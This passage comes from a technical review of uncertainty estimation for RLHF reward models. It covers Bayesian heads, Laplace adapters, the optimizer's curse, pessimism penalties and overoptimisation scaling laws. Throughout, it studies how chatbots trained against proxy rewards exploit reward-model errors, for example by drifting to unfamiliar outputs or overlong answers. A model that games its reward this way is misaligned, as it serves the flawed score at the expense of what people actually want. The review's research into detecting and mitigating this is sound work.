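Sending the judge 42.5 per cent of the pairs, selected by uncertainty, gained 86 per cent of the judge's advantage. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1 per cent raised accuracy to 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent for randomly selected pairs and 88.1 per cent for the judge alone. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than random selection for the same running time.

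These results show that u contains useful information, but random selection is a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues don't compare u with sending the judge the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50 per cent, which requires no Gaussian-process layer. They argue that a judge can't help much when people are divided, which is a good reason to prefer u. But benchmark pairs have a designated winner, so a prediction near 50 per cent may also be a good sign that the judge could help.

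The same system produced smaller gains when used to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a chatbot's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, the win rate was 28.1 per cent with no judge, 29.8 per cent when the judge received 18.3 per cent of pairs, selected by uncertainty, and 28.5 per cent when it received a similar number selected at random. Each win rate has a confidence interval of about two points either way. On MT-Bench, the best uncertainty-based run and the best random run tied at 7.71 out of 10.

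### Laplace approximations on adapters

A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) applies the Laplace approximation to these adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes this approximation as a normal distribution centred on the fitted adapter weights, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information, a form of the curvature that is never negative. The method then replaces the network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights, so the variance of a score is gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights.

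This is again a Bayesian linear head, with g as the features instead of h. It is also the tangent-kernel approximation, restricted to the adapters and taken at the end of training. The variance includes uncertainty about how the adapters change the features, which a last-layer method leaves out.

The memory and compute requirements are much higher. The covariance matrix for an adapter with 10 million weights would take up 800 terabytes. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which approximates the curvature by products of smaller matrices, compresses those matrices, and needs a backward pass through the network at test time.

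Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the method to reward models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label the data for a 70-million-parameter reward model. When the small model picked the best of many answers, the uncertainty penalty grew with the number of answers, as we would expect if its highest scores increasingly went to unfamiliar answers.

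They also combined the method with an ensemble. Their formula for the variance of the ensemble average assumes that the members' errors are independent, so it underestimates the variance if the members share errors from a common pretrained model.

### Models that predict their own variance

Another approach adds a second output to the network, which predicts a variance for each answer. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, did this at ByteDance to learn which suggested questions users of a chatbot would click on. If the two suggestions have predicted means μ₁ and μ₂ and predicted variances s₁² and s₂², the probability that a user prefers the first is

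σ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(s₁² + s₂²)/8) ).

The formula has the same form as the SNGP correction, but its variance has a different meaning. It describes how much the appeal of a suggestion varies from one occasion to the next. Yin and colleagues found that an earlier version of this approach tended to inflate the variances and made training unstable, so they add a penalty meant to keep each standard deviation near 1. (The printed loss gives this penalty the wrong sign, which would push the standard deviations away from 1.)

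Comparisons alone cannot determine such variances. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove this for the probit version of the model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a preference probability of 76 per cent, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

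To address this, they add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first 84 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent of the time. Its quality must then have a mean and standard deviation of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one dataset of divided opinions, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent when these labels were added.

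That improvement doesn't show that better variances help, because the extra labels also gave the network information about which answers are good. They came from a strong reward model or from DeepSeek language models, and none of the baselines received them. The labels also fit the theory poorly, because a fixed scorer gives an answer the same two labels every time, so no answer passes a threshold "84 per cent of the time". The variance learned from these labels partly reflects how hard the scorer is to predict, rather than how much people disagree.

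*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* predicts several quantiles of an answer's numerical rating instead of a variance. For each held-out rating, it counts how many gaps between quantiles an interval must span to cover that rating. With 999 held-out ratings and a target of 90 per cent, it uses the 900th smallest count to set the intervals for new answers. These intervals cover at least 90 per cent of new ratings on average, provided the new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Training a chatbot against the reward model changes that distribution, so the guarantee can fail during training.

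The last column describes what would happen with ten times as many comparisons or ratings of the same kind, because the effect of more data would show which type of uncertainty each method captures.

| Method | What varies | Kind | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | last-layer weights | epistemic | variance falls about tenfold |
| SNGP layer | weights on random features | epistemic | variance falls about tenfold |
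| Laplace on adapters | adapter weights | epistemic | variance falls about tenfold |
| Predicted variance | appeal of an answer across people or occasions | aleatoric | settles at the level of disagreement |
| Predicted quantiles | ratings of an answer | aleatoric | settles at the spread of the ratings |

The entries for the first three methods apply to directions that the data cover. A predicted variance can be low for an answer unlike any in the training data, because it is an ordinary network output and nothing makes it rise for such answers.

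### When different answers share one point

The main objection to Bayesian heads and Gaussian-process layers is that they treat the hidden states as certain. If two answers have the same hidden state, a Bayesian linear head, like an ensemble of linear heads, gives no epistemic uncertainty about which is better, even if nobody has compared such answers. Similarly, an SNGP layer gives a new kind of pair the same prediction and low variance as a familiar pair if the two pairs have the same hidden state.

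*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls this *feature collapse*, where a network maps inputs unlike its training data to the same region as that data. Training can encourage it by moving winners together and losers together, as in the deep-kernel example.

We can use the figures published by Xu and colleagues to check how much uncertainty their layer reports. With τ = 0.001, the prior variance of a logit is about 1,000, so a pair unrelated to all the training data should have u near 100 under the exact kernel. No pair in either benchmark had u above 10, and about 98 per cent were below 1.45. At u = 1.45 the variance is 0.11, the same as after 36 evenly split judgements of the same pair. The reported uncertainty is this low even though the training set had only 6,766 comparisons and the benchmarks come from other sources.

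Part of the reduction comes from using a finite number of random features. But if all hidden states were unrelated, 13,532 training inputs (each pair in both orders) and 4,096 features would still leave u at about 3.6 or more for a typical new pair. The hidden states must therefore be much closer together than unrelated states would be. This may be because the benchmark pairs resemble the training pairs in the ways that matter, or because the network has discarded the differences, but we can't determine which from the variance.

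The collapse can't be complete, because u was higher on average for the benchmarks than for the training data, and accuracy fell as u rose. The reported p-values, below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶, are so small mostly because there were thousands of pairs. If they were computed over individual pairs, they correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2.

Spectral normalisation is the standard way to address this objection. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction c(h) to their input h. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor L, the outputs for two inputs h and h' are at least (1 − L)‖h − h'‖ apart, so different inputs can't produce the same output when L is below 1. Spectral normalisation limits L by scaling down any weight matrix whose largest singular value, the most it can stretch a vector, is too big.

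The method can work well on small problems. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares two deep kernels on a simple two-class dataset. The one with an unrestricted network gave confident predictions even far from the data, while the one with residual connections and spectral normalisation gave close to ideal uncertainty estimates. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* uses the same combination.

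The guarantee doesn't apply to Xu and colleagues' reward model. They normalise only a linear layer in the last of the network's 32 blocks, and they set the limit to 1, which makes the lower bound (1 − L) zero. Even if every block had L = 0.5, the lower bound after 32 blocks would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the original distance.

Using the last token's hidden state weakens the guarantee further, because chat templates usually end every input with the same marker. All inputs then start from the same vector at that position, so the residual connections have no initial distance to preserve. Any information about the answers has to reach that hidden state through the corrections that the layers add. The final normalisation step also removes the hidden state's length, so two states that differ only in length become identical.

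A stricter limit would also conflict with the network's purpose, which is to separate answers that differ only by the word "not" and to bring paraphrases together. Preserving the original distances would make the variance more trustworthy but the features less useful. Xu and colleagues don't report results for their layer without spectral normalisation, so we can't tell whether the normalisation contributed to their results.

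A Laplace approximation on adapters answers the objection better, because it also captures uncertainty in how the features are computed. Suppose a network's score is a single hidden feature, a × accuracy + b × length, with fitted values a = b = 1. An accurate, short answer (1, 0) and an inaccurate, long one (0, 1) both score 1. A last-layer method gives the difference between their scores zero variance, because their feature values are equal. Now suppose a and b are uncertain, with independent priors of variance 1, and accuracy and length always rose together by equal amounts in the training pairs. The comparisons then provide information only about a + b, so the difference between the two scores, a − b, keeps its prior variance of 2.

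The approximation still covers only small changes around one set of fitted weights, whereas another training run might learn entirely different features. The eight adapters in *RewardUQ* can capture some of that variation because they train separately, although they all start from the same pretrained model.

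## What happens when the learned utility is maximised

Developers usually use a reward model to pick the best of many answers or to train a chatbot until its answers score highly, not only to predict comparisons. Both uses depend on the model's error on the highest-scoring answers. These scores are too high on average, even if the errors over all answers average zero.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to a prompt. Their true values are independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal noise of variance 1 to each. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. True value and noise have equal variance, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The highest-scoring answer therefore has an average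 true value of only 1.77. This is still much better than the average of 0 for a random answer, but a scorer without noise would pick an answer averaging 2.51.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives their proof, which does not assume normal distributions. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option, and at most as high a true value. The estimate minus the true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. If the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages at least zero for the chosen option.

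The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper stated. For three options with true values −1, 0 and 1 and unit noise, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the average overstatement from 0.22 to 0.54, compared with 0.85 for three options of equal value.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement in the normal case as (1 − h²)·s·κ, where s is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scores. With h² = 0.5, s = 1.41 and κ = 2.51, the formula gives the 1.77 above. The paper also considers a system that accepts a single proposed change whenever it scores above zero. If the change actually makes the system one unit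 worse and the noise has a standard deviation of one, an accepted change appears to improve the system by half a unit on average.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose ranking options by their posterior means. With the correct prior, an answer that scores y has a posterior mean of y/2, so the model predicts 1.77 for the chosen answer and is right on average. Choosing the highest score adds no further bias. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their explanation that this is because the decision maker knows the estimates but not the true values. The posterior mean is the average true value given all the estimates, including which one is highest.

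Halving every score doesn't change which answer ranks first, so here the correction only improves the forecast. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An answer that scores 2 with noise variance 0.25 has a posterior mean of 1.6, while one that scores 3 with noise variance 4 has a posterior mean of 0.6.

### A wrong prior, or a search that leaves the data

If the developer believes that true values have variance 4 when they have variance 1, the model keeps 80 per cent of each score instead of 50. The error then grows with the number of candidates:

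| Candidates | Highest score | Its true value | Predicted with the wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 4.36 |

Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection.

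In the table, a longer search finds better answers, but it can find worse ones if the noise has a different shape. Suppose one score in a hundred is faulty, with a noise standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. An answer that scores 4 has an average true value of 1.87, but one that scores 8 averages 0.08, because almost every score that high is faulty. The highest-scoring of ten candidates has an average true value of about 1. Among 10,000 candidates, about a hundred have faulty scores. The highest of these scores averages about 25, and the answer that received it has an average true value of about 0.25. Searching more candidates therefore produces a worse answer on average, even though the noise is unrelated to the answers' content.

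Errors can also depend on an option's content, and then the search will favour options that the model overrates. The linear-kernel model fitted to Alice's choices between 15 and 20 °C gave a utility that rises by 0.65 per degree. If her thermostat goes up to 40 °C, a program that maximises this utility will choose 40 °C. The model predicts that 40 °C is 13 units better than 20 °C, but it is 36 units worse.

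### Pessimism and the effective reward

A common precaution is *pessimism*, which lowers each answer's score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive the size of the penalty from the usual objective for training a chatbot,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the chatbot's distribution over answers, π₀ is its distribution before this training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly π is penalised for moving away from π₀, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a known reward, the best π is proportional to π₀·e^(r/β). Suppose instead that the reward is uncertain, with a normal posterior p with mean μ and variance σ². The task is to find the *effective reward*, the single number that should replace r.

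In the worst-case version, an imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q but pays β·KL(Q‖p) for doing so. The effective reward is the minimum of E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p). The adversary's best Q is proportional to p·e^(−r/β), which is again normal with variance σ² but has a lower mean m. The divergence between the two normal distributions is (m − μ)²/(2σ²), so the adversary minimises

m + β(m − μ)²/(2σ²).

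The minimum is at m = μ − σ²/β, and its value is

μ − σ²/(2β).

In the version that Hahami and colleagues call Bayesian, an answer with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability proportional to e^(r/β). Averaging over the posterior gives

E[e^(r/β)] = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)),

and the best π is π₀ times this average, rescaled. Comparing this with π₀·e^(r/β) gives an effective reward of

μ + σ²/(2β).

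The same posterior variance thus acts as a penalty in the worst-case reward and a bonus in the Bayesian one. With β = 0.5, a familiar answer with mean 1 and variance 0.1 has a worst-case reward of 0.9 and a Bayesian reward of 1.1. An unfamiliar answer with mean 0.8 and variance 0.6 has a worst-case reward of 0.2 and a Bayesian reward of 1.4.

A Bayesian posterior describes the uncertainty about the utility r, and the objective determines whether to avoid, ignore or seek that uncertainty. Averaging e^(r/β) over the posterior produces a bonus for uncertainty because the function is convex, so an overshoot in r raises the average more than an equal undershoot lowers it. Maximising the posterior expectation of the original objective instead replaces r with its mean μ, and the variance drops out. A bonus makes sense while a program is still collecting comparisons, because it can learn from a bad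 choice. A penalty makes sense for the final choice if the developer distrusts the prior, or if a terrible answer does more harm than an excellent one does good.

Any error in the variance also makes the penalty wrong. The slope of Alice's linear utility has a standard deviation of 0.12. With β = 1, the effective reward relative to 20 °C peaks at 65 °C, so the penalty would not stop the thermostat from going to its maximum. With β = 0.1, it peaks at a sensible 24.5 °C, but only because of the choice of β.

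### Three rules for ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The mean offers little protection if one model greatly overrates an answer, whereas the minimum offers protection as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it.

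Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases of the worst-case reward, which for any posterior is −β·ln E[e^(−r/β)]. It approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. For a normal posterior, it equals the mean minus σ²/(2β).

With few members and a small β, the variance rule can set the reward too low. Suppose eight members score an answer 2 and two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6. With β = 0.25, the exact worst-case reward is −0.6, but the variance rule gives −1.8, lower than any member's score.

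### Measuring the fall in quality

In the standard experiment, a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human judges. It labels comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from them, and the researchers optimise the proxy's score while tracking the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design with a gold model of 6 billion parameters and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion. They optimised either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell, closely following

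- d(a − b·d) for the best of n answers,
- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where d is the square root of the divergence from the original chatbot and a and b are fitted constants. For the best of n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for n = 100. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They interpret a and b with Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. If true values and noise are both normal and independent, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, as in the example with 100 answers. Such noise can therefore lower a but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to answers unlike the training data. Their example is a proxy that has learned that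 longer answers are better, which holds in its training data but not for much longer answers. They acknowledge that noise with rare large errors could also make the gold score fall.

Four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A penalty on the divergence acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

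Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, with the highest average gold score. This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, ln M 99.0 per cent and √M 80.3 per cent. √(ln M) was clearly the best fit only for the two larger proxies, and only with error-free labels. If the peak is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises it by 40 per cent.

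Their theory explains this slow growth with a model in which every answer has an independent normal value, which corresponds to a kernel that treats all answers as unrelated. M comparisons then provide information only about the answers they involve, at most 2M of them, and the largest of 2M normal draws grows as √(ln M). This ceiling doesn't apply if answers share features, because comparisons can then reveal the value of answers nobody has judged. Every test prompt in the experiments was new, so all of the measured gain came from such generalisation. The formula fits well, but the model doesn't fully explain why.

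### What the penalties achieve

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained members made some of the same mistakes.

A penalty based on the last layer of a single reward model can work better than one based on a small ensemble. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) computes an uncertainty of the form b√(hᵀM⁻¹h) from the hidden state h. In a test with a gold model, this uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

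A less severe form of pessimism penalises the chatbot's answers jointly, using the one set of last-layer weights that is worst for them as a whole. If two equally likely answers have hidden states h and −h, each would get a penalty on its own, but their joint penalty is zero because no single set of weights can overrate both. This version also compares the chatbot's answers with a set of reference answers. The table shows how often each method won or lost, as judged by GPT-4 and people, when the reward models were trained on human comparisons.

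| Method | Opponent | Dialogues, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per answer | No penalty | 33.5–27.0% | 50–30% |
| Penalty per answer | Ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0% | 64–26% |
| Joint penalty | No penalty | 31.0–20.0% | 75–18% |
| Joint penalty | Penalty per answer | 36.0–24.5% | 67–30% |
| Joint penalty | Reference answers, no penalty | 35.5–25.0% | 55–39% |

The last row is the fairest test of the joint penalty because both methods use the reference answers. The penalty's advantage on summaries is much smaller there than in the comparison with ordinary training, so the reference answers account for a good part of the improvement.

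The matrix M in the uncertainty formula is flawed because Zhang and colleagues build it by adding up hhᵀ for every answer in the training pairs, as if judges had scored each answer separately. A Bayesian linear head instead uses the difference between the two hidden states. If both answers in every pair had the same length, the comparisons would provide no evidence about whether judges prefer longer answers, but the formula would still give low uncertainty about this preference.

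*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* instead penalises the chatbot more for moving towards answers with a high variance. The paper trained GPT-2 with this rule in 80 runs and without it in another 80, using the variance from its ten-head ensemble, and scored the results with a larger reward model. With the rule, 5 per cent of runs ended up worse than the original chatbot, compared with 29 per cent without it. The average reward was 0.34 with the rule and 0.31 without, which is not a significant difference.

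The risk was also lower in six further tests with other chatbots, by 5 to 29 percentage points. In these tests, a language model gave each answer a range of scores. The training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The variance was therefore correct by construction, which isn't guaranteed with a real reward model.

(The paper's formula for the best policy, π₀·exp(r/(βσ²)) up to rescaling, omits a constant that should be subtracted from r. As printed, it would prefer an uncertain answer with a score of −2 to a certain one with the same score. The training runs did not use this formula.)

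Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses on answers unlike its training data. They trained the model both to score the training answers and to predict their next word, and called a new answer unsupported if it contained a word that this predictor ruled out. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9 per cent of pairs with supported answers but only 58.1 per cent of pairs with unsupported ones. As ordinary training went on, the chatbot produced more and more unsupported answers.

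Most of the methods compared in the paper still overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models, whose members can all overrate the same unfamiliar answer. The paper's own method gives unsupported words the lowest possible value and doesn't change the values of other words. The gold score kept rising with this method for all three proxy sizes.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that unfamiliarity is detectable. They trained reward models to discard information irrelevant to preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that had gained high scores by exploiting the reward model were consistently outliers in its hidden states, compared with the chatbot's answers before reinforcement learning. Their measure of distance has the same quadratic form as the variance of a Bayesian linear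 head, and they prove that penalising it is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

### A bias that all the data share

Posterior variance can flag an answer that is unlike the training data, if the features preserve the difference, but not an error that the comparisons support.

Maximising the learned utility can favour overlong answers because of either extrapolation or bias in the judgments. Suppose all training answers have between 50 and 300 words, and the longer ones really are better. A model that also gives a high score to an answer of 2,000 words is extrapolating, and with a suitable kernel its posterior variance there will be large. Bias arises if judges tend to pick the longer answer even when it is no better. Suppose that, in a linear model, this tendency adds 0.5 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of length. If the length coefficient has prior variance 1 and each comparison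 has a curvature weight of 0.2 and a length difference of one standard deviation, the coefficient's posterior standard deviation is 0.22 after 100 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. More comparisons therefore reduce the posterior uncertainty but leave the bias at 0.5.

Choosing among ordinary answers limits the harm from the judges' taste for length. If substance and length are independent and equally variable, the answer that best fits the judges' taste out of 100 has an average substance of 2.24, compared with 2.51 for a perfect scorer's choice. Reinforcement learning can do more harm because it can keep making answers longer.

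A variance penalty can even strengthen the bias. Suppose the model estimates the value of substance as 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value of length as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An answer with 2 units of extra substance has a mean reward of 2 and a variance of 1. One with 3 units of extra length has a mean reward of 1.5 and almost no variance. With β = 0.5, the worst-case rewards are 1.0 and 1.5, so the penalty reverses the ranking in favour of the longer answer.

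Ensembles have the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging enough reward models reduces overoptimisation if their errors average to zero. If the models share a bias, the chatbot converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

Experiments with a gold model can't measure this problem, because the model that labels the comparisons also defines true quality. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want. The tests by Aouad and colleagues and the main experiments by Dai and colleagues have the same limitation.

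Collecting new comparisons during training also helps with only one of the two problems. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, would raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k, if a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up. The fresh comparisons make the reward model familiar with the answers that the chatbot has started to produce. If they come from the same judges, though, they will reflect the same preference for longer answers. Asking judges to compare only answers of equal length would keep that preference out of the data. The length coefficient would then keep its prior variance, and a model that computes uncertainty from differences would correctly remain uncertain about whether longer answers are better.
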